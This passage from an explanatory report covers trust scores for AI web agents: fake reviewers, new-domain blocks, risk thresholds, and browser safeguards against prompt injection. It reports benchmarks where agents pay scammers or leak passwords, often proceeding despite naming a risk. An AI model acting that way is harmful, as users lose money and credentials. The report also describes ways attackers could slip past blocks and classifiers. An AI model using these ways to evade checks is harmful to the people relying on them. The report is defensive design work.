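Xiong and colleagues recommend that raters put down a deposit, which they lose if someone successfully disputes their report. An attacker who creates a thousand fake raters with deposits of $5 each would risk $5,000. But if no one can prove the reports false, the attacker gets the money back and loses only the interest, which is $250 a year at 5 percent. Deposits may also discourage honest users, who gain little from reporting a bad shop.

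**Proof of personhood** is a credential that each person can get only once, so it would limit a user with fifty agents to one vote. Cryptography can let people prove that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one, although the issuer may already have collected sensitive data. Attackers could pay people for the use of their credentials, so a fake identity would cost whatever someone will accept for theirs. A real person can also lie about a shop, since, as Ramji and colleagues point out, these credentials certify who someone is, not the quality of a service.

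The company that runs an agent already knows which account the agent belongs to and often has a payment card on file. It could sign each report to confirm that it came from a paying customer who had not reported on that site before. With subscriptions at $20 a month, fake raters would then be far more expensive than they are on Base.

The scheme would have to trust the vendor, which might run its own marketplace or sell advertising to the shops it helps to score. An attacker could also become a vendor and vouch for its own fake identities. Max-flow trust can limit both problems if the scheme gives each vendor a fixed capacity that all its customers share. Someone still has to set those capacities, and people who run their own agents would need another way to take part.

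**Signed requests.** Web Bot Auth, developed through the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets an agent prove who operates it. The operator publishes a public key on its own domain, and the agent signs its web requests with the matching secret key. A website can then check the signature, and a reputation service could check reports in the same way. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) also lists new agent protocols from Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, which could connect an agent to a payment account.

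Such a signature normally identifies the operator, not the customer. It would stop an attacker from impersonating OpenAI's agent, but not from opening many OpenAI accounts. It also makes cloaking easier, because a malicious site no longer has to guess which visitors are agents. Companies that filter traffic for many websites, such as Cloudflare, could gain a lot of power by deciding which keys to recognize.

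### Fake feedback in the ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is an open registry that leaves protection against fake identities to others. Anyone can register an agent or rate one. The contract's only rule against fake ratings is that an agent's owner or authorized operator can't rate it, and an owner can get around this by sending a little money to a new wallet and rating the agent from there.

*AgentValve* reports that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026, but most may not belong to working agents. In the data Xiong and colleagues collected up to May, only 3 percent of registered agents on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. On Ethereum, 1 percent of wallets held 58.5 percent of the agents.

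To find fake raters, Xiong and colleagues looked up which wallet had first sent money to each reviewer. They followed these payments back and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source. They then removed the flagged reviews:

| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
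| Rated agents left without any reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared source of money doesn't prove that reviewers are fake, because a platform might fund wallets for many unrelated customers. But other evidence also suggests that much of the feedback isn't genuine. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 normally uses there, and some groups moved through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels.

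Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Chain. Some of the flagged reviews may be automated filler rather than attempts to promote an agent.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry group reviewers by funding source and limit each group's total influence. This would work against the attackers they found, who made little effort to hide the connection between their wallets. A more careful attacker could fund each wallet from a different source. How hard it is to create fake reviewers would then depend on how hard it is to get money that nobody can trace to the same person.

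## Handling new sites that have no record

When identities are easy to create, an attacker can use them to escape a bad record as well as to invent supporters. Abandoning an identity with a bad record for a new one is called whitewashing. For example, the owner of a fake shop can reopen it at a new address. The new site then has no record, just like an honest shop that has just opened. This lack of evidence is called the cold start problem. If agents trust new sites, whitewashing works, but if they refuse to deal with new sites, honest ones never get the visits they need to build a record.

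### Why free names make newcomers pay

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) used game theory to find out whether a community can avoid this dilemma. In their model, players meet in random pairs over many rounds, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but players can change names for free.

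If names were permanent, players could refuse to cooperate with anyone who had just cheated, and cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. But a cheat who can get a new name for free can come back in the next round as a newcomer. The players could agree to stop cooperating for good once anyone has cheated, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

A more robust convention makes newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans cheat some of the newcomers they meet, and the newcomers cooperate anyway in order to become veterans. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round. The veterans must cheat newcomers often enough to make a fresh start unattractive:

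1. A veteran who cheats another veteran gets 2 points instead of 1, a gain of 1.
2. If the cheat returns as a newcomer, nine in ten of the other players are veterans, who each cheat newcomers with probability q. Each such loss is 2 points, so the expected loss is 1.8q. The cheat also gives up the 0.1q that veterans gain on average from newcomers, which brings the total to 1.9q.
3. The cheat has a 90 percent chance of still being in the game for that round, so the expected cost is 1.71q.
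4. Cheating stops paying once 1.71q reaches 1, so q must be at least 0.585.

The players then average 0.947 points per round, compared with 1 if everyone always cooperated. The average loss is small, but newcomers bear it, scoring slightly below zero in their first round.

Newcomers have to be worse off than veterans, or cheats would keep changing their names. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer something from newcomers to veterans. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable convention can do noticeably better than this in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

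Refusing to buy from new shops is wasteful because the shop loses a sale and the customer may lose a better offer. A discount at least benefits the customer, and Friedman and Resnick note that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices. But discounts don't deter a fake shop, which can advertise any price because it never delivers. A new shop could instead agree to be paid only after the goods arrive.

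The model also assumes that cheating gains only 1 point. In the example above, if cheating gained more than about 1.8 points, one round of dues would not be enough even if veterans cheated every newcomer. A stolen card number can be worth far more than an honest sale, so a new site may have to prove itself over many transactions.

### Entry fees and permanent names

If the fee for starting again is high enough, players can trust newcomers from the first round. But a fee deters some people more than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. If a dollar is worth 1 point to a poor player, the fee would have to be about $111 to stop rich players from cheating and re-entering. But players earn about 10 points over an average stay of ten rounds, so a poor player wouldn't pay more than $10.

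Domain names already have an entry fee, and its size seems to affect how many are registered for abuse. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) examined about 28,000 domains that attackers had registered for phishing. Each dollar off the price was associated with 49 percent more malicious domains, and strict registration restrictions with 63 percent fewer. In a second model, restrictions were associated with only about a 19 percent lower likelihood that a given domain was malicious, so they may deter many honest owners too.

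These are correlations, and a higher price may just move attackers elsewhere. Nosyk and colleagues cite China's .cn ending, whose registry tightened its requirements and raised the minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. Spammers then switched to other endings.

Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is an identifier that nobody can replace. A trusted intermediary would check each person's identity and certify one pseudonym per person in each community. It would use a blind signature, a cryptographic way to sign the pseudonym without seeing it, so it wouldn't learn which pseudonym belonged to whom. Players could then distrust anyone without a certificate, and poor players could still take part. For online shops, the identifier would have to belong to the person behind the shop, since anyone can set up another company.

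### Starting scores and borrowed trust

Cairn gives an unrated site a neutral score of 0.5 with a confidence of 0. The confidence value distinguishes an unknown site from a mediocre one, but an agent that looks only at the score would reward whitewashing, where a shop with many fraud reports could get back to 0.5 by changing its domain. The agent therefore has to treat zero confidence as a reason for caution.

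EigenTrust starts newcomers at zero, the same score that known bad peers get, so a bad peer gains nothing by returning under a new identity. To give newcomers a chance, Kamvar and colleagues reserved 10 percent of download choices for peers with a score of zero. Attackers can crowd honest newcomers out of this reserve. If 99 fake peers and one honest newcomer offer a file, the newcomer gets only 1 percent of the reserve, or one request in 1,000. The reserve would also be too dangerous for shopping agents, because a card number sent to a fake shop can't be taken back, whereas someone who downloads a fake file can try another peer.

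A scheme could also base a new site's starting score on how often similar new sites turn out to be malicious. Interisle (2026), a consulting firm, counted 85 million domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com and .shop, and found that 10 percent had appeared on blocklists by May 2026. The share of new domains that were malicious and on a blocklist was 4.9 percent for .com, 34.6 percent for .top and 72.9 percent for .locker. A new .com site would therefore get a better starting score than a new .locker site. But .com also had the most malicious registrations, at 1.9 million, and an attacker can get the better score by registering a .com domain for about $10.

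A new domain may also belong to a group of similar domains, some of which already have a record. Interisle found 442 .pink domains at one registrar whose names consisted of "teleg" and four random letters. Attackers used them to phish users of the messaging service Telegram, but only 77 were on the blocklists that Interisle follows. An agent that reached one of the others would have found no complaints about it, but could have recognized the pattern. Attackers can make such patterns harder to spot by spreading their registrations over several days and registrars.

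A new site can inherit trust from a company that already has a good record, but a reputable host is weak evidence that a site is safe. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.36 million domains that attackers had apparently registered themselves, and about 43 percent of them used Cloudflare's network.

A new site has a stronger claim to trust when a known owner vouches for it. A retailer that announces a new address on its old website risks its reputation if the new site cheats customers. The agent must check the announcement on the old site, because a fake site can claim any owner. Even then, an attacker who broke into the old site could have posted it.

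### What a 30-day block would cost

Many security companies treat new domains as suspect for an initial period. Spamhaus puts them on a blocklist for 24 hours because honest owners rarely use a domain on its first day. Palo Alto Networks recommends blocking domains registered within the last 32 days, and rates a site as low-risk only after at least 90 days of harmless activity.

Cisco starts a 24-hour timer when one of its users first looks up a domain. The first lookup always gets through, and the domain takes about five minutes to appear on Cisco's list of new domains. An attacker who gave every agent its own new subdomain might therefore avoid the block each time. Cisco warns that many of the domains on the list are harmless, and recommends that customers at first only monitor them.

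Interisle's figures allow a rough estimate of how a 30-day block would affect honest owners. Because blocklists miss some malicious domains and are slow to add others, Interisle projects that attackers may have registered about 20 percent of 2025's new domains. If 10 to 20 percent were malicious, between 68 and 76 million were honest. If owners registered domains at a steady rate, a 30-day block would cover 5.6 to 6.3 million honest domains and 0.7 to 1.4 million malicious ones at any time, or between four and nine honest domains for every malicious one. Each honest domain would be blocked for 8 percent of its first year.

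The actual harm to honest sites would probably be smaller, because many owners take weeks to build a site. But some sites, such as an appeal for earthquake victims, need visitors immediately.

The benefit of blocking new domains depends on how soon attackers use them. In Mashood and Nabeel's data, 7.4 percent of the attackers' domains were first detected within a day of registration and 29.9 percent within a week, but the median was 60 days. A 30-day block would have kept between 30 and 50 percent of them blocked until they were detected. A seven-day block would have done this for almost 30 percent while blocking honest owners' sites for less than a quarter as long, so the first week of a block is the most worthwhile.

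Attackers can also wait for a block to end. In November and December 2025, customers of one Japanese registrar bought more than a million .bond domains for about 75 cents each, nearly all with computer-generated names. Interisle reports that blocklists didn't start adding these domains faster until late March 2026.

### Why someone must keep visiting unproven sites

Cairn's developers also used their simulation to test what happens when agents avoid unproven parties altogether. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, they compared three ways of choosing whom to ask for an answer when some agents, the liars, always answered wrongly:

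| Method | Whom an agent asks | F1 for detecting liars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any agent, with equal probability | 1.00 |
| Trust-weighted | Any agent, with probability proportional to its score | 0.94 |
| Hard filter | Only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged agents that are liars, with recall, the share of liars that the system flags. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so F1 is high only if both are high. If the hard filter never flagged an honest agent, an F1 of 0.07 would mean it caught fewer than 4 percent of the liars.

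Random and trust-weighted selection both send some requests to agents with low scores, which receive more bad ratings when they answer wrongly. The hard filter blocks requests to these agents, so they receive no further ratings. The filter also excludes honest newcomers, because an agent without ratings has a confidence of 0.

Despite its low F1, the filter may have protected agents from wrong answers by keeping them away from both liars and newcomers, but then the system can't learn which newcomers are honest. Random selection gathers evidence about newcomers, but on the web it would mean giving users' card numbers to unknown shops.

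Test agents with invented card numbers and no access to users' data could gather evidence about new sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a simpler system, in which a crawler without access to users' data records public web addresses. ChatGPT automatically opens only addresses that the crawler has already found. For any other address, it looks for a different site or warns the user.

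This rule is meant to stop private data from leaking through a URL, and OpenAI cautions that it doesn't make a page's content trustworthy. But it does mean that a visitor with no private data to steal reaches the page before the user's agent. OpenAI also handles some established sites like new ones, because it asks users to confirm every link to sites that have opted out of being catalogued.

Test agents couldn't examine every new site thoroughly. In 2025, 85 million domains were registered, or about 233,000 a day, and buying a $20 item from each would cost $4.7 million a day. A scheme could limit test purchases to shops that users' agents have asked about.

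A single test visit may not expose a malicious site. If a site attacks a random share p of its visitors, the chance that n visits include at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Five visits have a 97 percent chance of exposing a site that attacks half its visitors. If the site attacks only one in 100, a 95 percent chance takes 299 visits, and even this assumes that the site can't recognize the test agents.

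### When an established site turns bad

An established site that turns malicious poses the opposite problem, because it has plenty of favourable evidence that no longer applies. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players don't know which round will be their last, so veterans always have a reason to protect their reputations. A shop owner who plans to close has less reason, and may use the shop's reputation to commit a final round of fraud or sell it to someone who will.

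Giving old praise less weight over time limits the damage. Suppose a shop has had ten customers a day for years, and all of them left good reports. It then starts cheating every customer, and they all report it. If reports lose half their weight every h days, good reports make up a share of 2^(−d/h) of the total weight after d days of fraud. This share falls to 50 percent after exactly one half-life. A threshold of 90 percent would catch the fraud sooner, but a short half-life also erases the record of an honest shop with only one report a month:

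| Half-life | Time until the good share falls to 90% | Customers cheated by then | Total weight of the small shop's reports, just after a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 11 hours | 5 | 1 |
| 30 days | 4.6 days | 46 | 2 |
| 365 days | 55 days | 555 | 18 |

A half-life of about a month seems reasonable for the busy shop, but it would leave the small shop almost a newcomer forever. The original version of Beta reputation avoids this by reducing a report's weight with each later report instead of each day. With a half-life of 30 reports, five bad reports in a row would bring either shop's good share below 90 percent, and the small shop's record would keep a total weight of about 44 reports.

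However, the small shop could then stay trusted because of praise from years ago, perhaps earned under a different owner. A scheme could therefore also gradually reduce the weight of praise, for example by half each year.

An agent should also look up the score again just before it pays, because Cairn's developers found that a saved copy doesn't reflect fading until someone submits a new rating.

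## Turning a score into permission to read, act or disclose

Once an agent has an up-to-date score for a site, its software has to decide whether the score is good enough for the agent's next action. A strict threshold stops more attacks but also blocks many honest sites. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Setting a threshold

Let p be the chance that an action harms the user, L the loss if it does, and B the cost of blocking an action that would have been harmless. Allowing the action costs p·L on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)·B. The agent should therefore block when:

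p·L > (1 − p)·B

This is the same as blocking when p is greater than B/(L + B). Suppose an attack would cost the user $500 (L) and a wrong block would waste 50 cents' worth of the user's time (B). The threshold is then 0.5/500.5, or about 0.1 percent, so the agent should block even an action that has a 99.8 percent chance of being harmless.

Most trust scores are not probabilities, so a scheme has to convert them first. This is easiest with odds, p/(1 − p), because the agent should block when the odds of harm exceed B/L, which is 0.001 in this example. The designer looks at the scores of sites known to be hostile or honest. If 30 percent of the hostile sites score below 0.2 but only 1 percent of the honest ones do, a score below 0.2 multiplies the odds of harm by 30. If the odds were 0.0001 before the lookup, they are now 0.003, and the agent should block. A high score lowers the odds in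 the same way.

### Why rare attacks are hard to block

Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 in a million. If an agent opened these pages at random and every injection cost its user $500, the odds of harm before any other evidence would be about 0.000008. Evidence would have to raise those odds about 124-fold to reach the threshold of 0.001.

A flag from a detector that caught every injected page and wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean ones would raise the odds of an injection only 100-fold. The detector would flag about 12 million of the 1.2 billion pages, and fewer than 10,000 of those would contain an injection. At 50 cents each, the wrong blocks would cost $6 million, while the correct ones would save $4.8 million.

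The share of pages with an injection is not the chance of harm per visit, however, and the two could differ greatly in either direction:

- Agents don't open pages at random. They follow search results and links, which attackers try to manipulate, but they probably also spend much of their time on popular sites, where injections are less common.
- Most injections do no harm. Many of those in the crawl were aimed at scrapers, and current models rarely followed them.
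- A fake shop can take the user's money without any injection, so the crawl figures don't include it.
- One task may involve dozens of pages, and each adds to the risk.

A scheme's operator would need to estimate p from agents' own visits, separately for each kind of task. Sometimes p will start above the threshold. If 5 percent of the newly opened shops that agents find are fake, the odds of harm from buying at one are about 53 times the threshold before anyone checks its score. The score then serves mainly to clear honest shops, which requires strong favourable evidence.

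### Different thresholds for different actions

The same site can be safe enough to read but not to pay, because L and B change with the action. The amounts in this table are invented:

| Action | L | B | Block when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a page with no accounts or private data within reach | $1 | $0.10 | 9% |
| Read a page while logged in to the user's email | $500 | $0.10 | 0.02% |
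| Pay $40 with a single-use card number | $40 | $2 | 4.8% |
| Give the site the user's main card number | $500 | $2 | 0.4% |
| Give the site a scan of the user's passport | $5,000 | $2 | 0.04% |

Logging the agent out of the user's email raises the acceptable risk for reading a page by a factor of about 450. Few trust scores could provide evidence strong enough to match that, so limiting what the agent can reach may achieve more than improving the score. A single-use card number similarly limits a thief to the price of the purchase.

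An agent can also ask the user. Suppose each prompt takes attention worth 5 cents and the user always answers correctly. If L is $500 and B is 50 cents, asking is the cheapest option when p is between 0.01 percent and 90 percent. But if the user approves half of all harmful requests out of habit, asking is cheapest only when p is between 0.02 percent and 0.18 percent. Above 0.18 percent, the agent should block without asking.

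OpenAI warns that strict site lists cause frequent false alarms, which can train people to click through prompts without thinking. A score that clears more honest sites would therefore make the remaining prompts more useful.

### Site restrictions in current products

Current products mostly rely on lists and on checks of whether a site is relevant to the task. Some restrictions keep the agent away from sites likely to be harmful, which lowers p. Others apply to sites that are usually legitimate, such as banks, because a mistake there could be expensive.

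Microsoft Edge comes closest to using a trust score. According to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, users can choose between three levels:

- **Light** lets the agent act on most sites without asking.
- **Balanced**, the recommended level, lets it act on popular, commonly trusted sites, but requires the user's approval for unfamiliar ones.
- **Strict** requires approval for every site.

The user can approve a site once or always. Permanent approval is risky because a site can change hands or turn malicious. Agents could check the site's score on every visit and withdraw approval if it is too low. The agent can't use saved passwords or payment details, but it shares the browser's cookies, so it can act on any permitted site where the user is logged in.

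Edge also uses blocklists. In the preview version described in Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), the agent can't bypass warnings from SmartScreen, the company's list of confirmed scam, phishing and malware sites. Microsoft also keeps a separate list of sites that are unsafe for the agent, and can add to it within hours. The business version, described in Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot*, is stricter: the agent can browse only domains that an administrator has allowed, and a block overrides any permission.

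Chrome limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. It applies these limits to origins, which are combinations of a protocol, a host name and a port, so two subdomains of one site count separately. Parker explained in December 2025 that a separate component must approve each new origin. This component never receives the content of web pages, so a malicious page can't influence it to admit another site. Under this design, the model also doesn't receive frames from unrelated origins, such as advertisements. The first version tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act.

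A site can be relevant but dishonest, like a fake kettle shop shown to a user who wants a kettle. A trust score could fill this gap. Chrome's other checks reduce the possible loss. The agent asks the user before opening any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before signing in with a saved password. It is also meant to pause before completing a purchase.

Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, blocks some categories of sites entirely. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, these include adult sites and known sources of pirated content, though the company has probably not found every such site. Claude asks for permission before opening financial sites, although *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still lists them as blocked by default. By default, Claude works without pausing unless an action needs approval, according to *Using Claude in Chrome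 safely*. Whatever mode the user chooses, the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* requires explicit permission before Claude enters potentially sensitive information on a website, and prohibits it from making purchases.

Some evidence suggests that such restrictions help. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that safeguards including site permissions, blocked categories and confirmations helped cut the success rate of attacks from 23.6 to 11.2 percent during the extension's pilot. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the site restrictions.

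OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation, and lets ChatGPT open an address automatically only if a crawler has already found it. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a related safeguard, which checks whether the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. The safeguard protects the user's data even on a site with an excellent score, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether a shop is honest.

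OpenAI does not rely on lists of trusted sites, partly because many legitimate sites use redirects, which forward the visitor to another address. If the agent's software checks only the first domain in a link, an attacker may be able to use a trusted site's redirect to send the agent to a hostile site. The software should check every address in the chain before requesting it, and base the agent's permissions on the site where the agent ends up. It must also repeat the check, as Chrome does, when an open page moves to another site by itself.

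### Whether agents notice warning signs by themselves

ScamWorld, a November 2026 test, suggests that agents seldom investigate unfamiliar sites, so a trust score could help them. The agents fell for 11 to 35 percent of the scams, depending on the model.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test but changed what some of the agents could see. Hiding the site's address increased the share of scams that succeeded by only 2 percentage points, so the agents can't have been using the address much. Removing fake reviews, trust seals and team pages increased the share by 5 points, which may have been chance.

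The researchers also told agents running on Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash that they could consult other websites, but none did in 100 episodes. After the main warning sign appeared, the deceived agents opened a page on the scam site with its terms, reviews, contact details or background in only 13 of 492 cases.

Scams succeeded less often when the user's request included one sentence warning that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying. On three models, the share of successful scams fell from about 28 to 4 percent, and the share of tasks completed on legitimate sites fell by 3 points. With L at $500 and B at 50 cents, the warning would be worth adding if more than about one site in 8,000 were a scam.

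An agent may notice a warning sign and still continue. In 45 percent of the cases where an agent fell for a scam, it had mentioned a specific risk before the final step. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private landlord, which the site said would not count towards the rent, and then paid it. Most of the deceived agents that expressed concern gave the user's request as their reason for continuing. Showing an agent a low trust score might therefore have little effect on its own, so the browser should enforce the block itself.

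The agents went ahead with 28 percent of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2 percent of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

CredLeakBench, from October 2026, gives less reason for confidence. Ahmed and colleagues gave agents passwords and personal data for 15 invented services, then led them to fake or insecure login pages. In one setting the user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in, while in the other the agent was only sorting the user's email. When the user asked the agent to sign in, the seven models tested leaked data in 20 to 77 percent of the phishing cases.

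GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest failure rate in ScamWorld, at 11 percent, but leaked data in half of these CredLeakBench cases. The different instructions may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that ScamWorld's sites always had a warning sign in their content, whereas most of CredLeakBench's fake login pages differed from the real ones only in their address.

The agents also reacted very differently to two connection problems. Averaged over both settings, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked data in 51.6 percent of cases with an unencrypted connection, but in only 4.7 percent of those with a certificate warning. When the user had asked for the login, the rates were 90.6 and 9.4 percent. Either problem could let someone on the network steal the password, but a certificate problem produced a full warning page, while the only sign of an unencrypted connection was "http" in the address. Agents may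 likewise overlook a low trust score unless it comes with an explicit warning.

### What an external score could add

Neither benchmark gave agents a trust score, so its benefit is a matter of inference. The closest evidence comes from a tool that Ahmed and colleagues provided in some of the login tests, which compared a link with the service's official domain. These are the results, in percent, when the user asked the agent to sign in:

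| Model | Phishing cases with a leak, no help | Phishing cases with a leak, with the tool | Genuine logins not attempted, no help | Genuine logins not attempted, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 25.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3 | 20.3 | 14.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
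| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5 | 39.1 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 62.5 | 5.2 | 23.4 |

For four of the models, the tool reduced both leaks and missed logins. Telling agents to be cautious usually improved one but worsened the other. With cautious instead of neutral instructions, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 60 to 9 percent, but the share of genuine logins it didn't attempt rose from 0 to 47 percent. This suggests the agents lacked information about the site more than they lacked caution, and a trust score would provide some of that information.

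The gains from a trust score would probably be smaller, because the tool knew the official domain of every service, whereas a score for an unfamiliar shop is only an estimate. In 12.5 percent of the phishing cases, the site used the correct domain over an unencrypted connection. With the tool, the two Claude models still leaked data in exactly 12.5 percent of cases, as we would expect if they caught every fake domain and missed every unencrypted connection. A high score for the domain wouldn't reveal an unencrypted connection either.

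A scheme could do more good if it also directed agents to the right site, because an agent that learns only that a site is untrustworthy may give up on the task. In another part of CredLeakBench, the phishing message concerned a real task, such as a bill the user had to handle, and the agent could find the genuine address or domain in its records or in an old email. The best model, GPT-5-mini, safely logged in to the genuine site in only 27.7 percent of these cases. Opus 4.8 never leaked anything, but it never reached the genuine site either. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 38 percent of cases when its records contained the full login address, compared with 17 percent when it had to find the domain in an email.

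### Hiding untrusted parts of a page

Several defences work without any information about a site's reputation. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes one that hides text written by strangers from the agent:

1. Rules for each site mark the regions that its owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments.
2. The browser replaces these regions with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page.
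3. If the agent needs information from a region, it sends a question to a second model, which reads the hidden text.
4. The second model can answer only with a number, a date, true or false, or a choice from a fixed list. An injected instruction can't pass through such an answer.

None of the attacks in a strengthened version of the WASP benchmark succeeded against this defence. On 100 tasks across ten test websites, agents did about as well with the defence as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On a copy of GitLab, agents couldn't complete tasks that required free text from a hidden region unless the user approved the text first.

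An attacker can still make the second model give a wrong answer, such as marking a harmless issue as critical. The guarantee also depends on the rules being complete. When a language model wrote the rules, it missed none of the types of untrusted region on Reddit, about 6 percent on Booking.com and 8.5 percent on GitLab.

The agent still reads everything the site's owner writes, so the paper suggests using masking on a list of trusted domains and less certain defences elsewhere. It cites an estimate that 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic, so even a short list could cover many visits. A trust score could extend the list to smaller sites. Combining the two would address both hostile domains, which the score is meant to keep out, and hostile content on reputable domains, which masking deals with.

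### Sandboxing the browser

A sandbox limits what an agent can do even after an attacker has taken control of it. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, built one that checks the requests a browser sends to websites. Clicks are hard to control directly, because a click at the same place on the screen may open an email or delete it. The request that follows makes the difference clear. The system works as follows:

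1. A site's developers publish a list that matches each type of request to an action, such as placing an order.
2. The developers or a trusted third party write policies for these actions. One might allow orders up to a chosen amount.
3. A language model reads the user's request, but no web pages, and selects the fewest policies that the task requires. The user confirms them.
4. The browser blocks any request that the policies don't allow.

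The researchers simulated an agent under an attacker's complete control by writing scripts that attempted 12 attacks on GitLab, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token. The sandbox blocked all 12 and made browsing 7 to 15 percent slower. In a separate test on shopping, travel and software sites, three models selected the right policies for at least 94 percent of tasks in each category.

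The sandbox can't prevent misuse of a permitted action. If the agent is allowed to post comments, an attacker can make it post a malicious one. A $50 spending limit doesn't stop a fake shop from taking $49.

Meng and colleagues reject a request such as "purchase a coffee maker" because it doesn't name a site, so the system can't tell which permissions to grant. Trust scores could be used to draw up a short list of shops for the user to approve. They could also help decide which sites' lists of actions to believe. The sandbox relies on developers to describe these actions honestly, but a hostile site could describe a request that sends it the user's address as a harmless page view.

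### Detecting injections with a classifier

An injection classifier checks each page for malicious instructions before the agent acts on it. BrowseSafe, the classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained, takes less than a second per page. In their test it caught 84.1 percent of the injected pages, and 97.8 percent of the pages it flagged contained an injection.

The second figure would be far lower on the open web. About half the test pages were malicious, and the results imply that BrowseSafe wrongly flagged about 1.7 percent of the clean ones. If 8 pages in a million were injected, only about one in 2,500 flagged pages would contain an injection.

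BrowseSafe also depends on having seen similar attacks. Its F1 score fell from 0.90 in the standard test to 0.79 when injections appeared in kinds of places missing from the training data. Across more than 20 models tested as detectors, average accuracy fell from 90 to 81 percent when a page contained three harmless elements that resembled injections, such as hidden form fields.

A flag from BrowseSafe multiplies the odds of an injection by about 50. That is too little to justify a block in the earlier example, which needed a factor of 124, but it would justify a response that costs less than 20 cents per false alarm. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a slower, more capable model. Chrome's classifier stops the agent from acting on suspicious content, which may be less disruptive than closing the page.

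A trust score could provide the missing evidence. If low-scoring sites had 2.5 times the usual odds of an injection, a classifier flag on one of them would justify a block. This works only if the score's errors are independent of the classifier's.

The same calculation could make agents less safe on reputable sites. If a high score divided the odds that text is malicious by ten, the classifier would need evidence ten times stronger to block a malicious comment there, even though the site's good record is weak evidence about the commenter. The agent's software should therefore apply the score only to text that the site's owner controls, and estimate the odds for comments and listings separately.

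## How websites respond when agents follow scores

If agents check a site's score before they read the site or pay it, a high score brings customers, so site owners will pay to get one. This makes the score less reliable. For example, a clean ten-year record is good evidence that a shop is trustworthy, but it becomes weaker evidence once people trade such records.

### Reputation as an asset

A website owner can build a reputation by treating customers well, then sell it with the site, charge others to publish there, or use up the reputation by cheating the customers it attracts.

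*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market where a firm's only asset is its name and customers can't see when the name changes hands. In this model, firms always trade names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. Roughly, if customers believed that only good firms bought them, they would trust every good name, so a dishonest firm would profit from buying one too. In the later model of *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), a name's price rises after a success and falls after a failure, so an attacker would have to pay more for a site with a better record.

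Being able to sell a name gives an owner who is about to retire a reason to protect it. Filipovich (2000) examined whether this incentive does any good in several model economies and found that trade in names didn't improve outcomes and could make them worse.

If a scheme detected sales and treated each sold domain as new, a good score would lose most of its resale value. Honest owners would lose that value too, so they would have less reason to behave well in their last months of ownership.

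### When cheating pays

Suppose a shop's score brings it 500 customers a month through agents, and it makes $4 on each, so its standing earns V = $2,000 a month. The owner discounts future income by r = 2 percent a month, to allow for interest and the chance that the business fails anyway. The future earnings are then worth V/r = $100,000 today. If cheating would destroy the shop's standing, an owner who cares only about money will cheat when the one-off gain, G, is larger than that:

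G > V/r

If the owner can steal $500 from each customer whose card number the shop receives, the owner needs 200 customers, or 12 days, to reach $100,000. If agents pay with single-use card numbers that limit each theft to a $40 order, the owner needs 2,500 customers, or five months, and someone would probably notice before then.

A busier shop is no safer by this calculation. With ten times as many customers, its standing would be worth $1 million, but the owner could also steal ten times as fast, so cheating would still become profitable after 12 days. The result depends on the profit from an honest sale, the gain from a theft and the time before the score falls.

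Several things make cheating more attractive:

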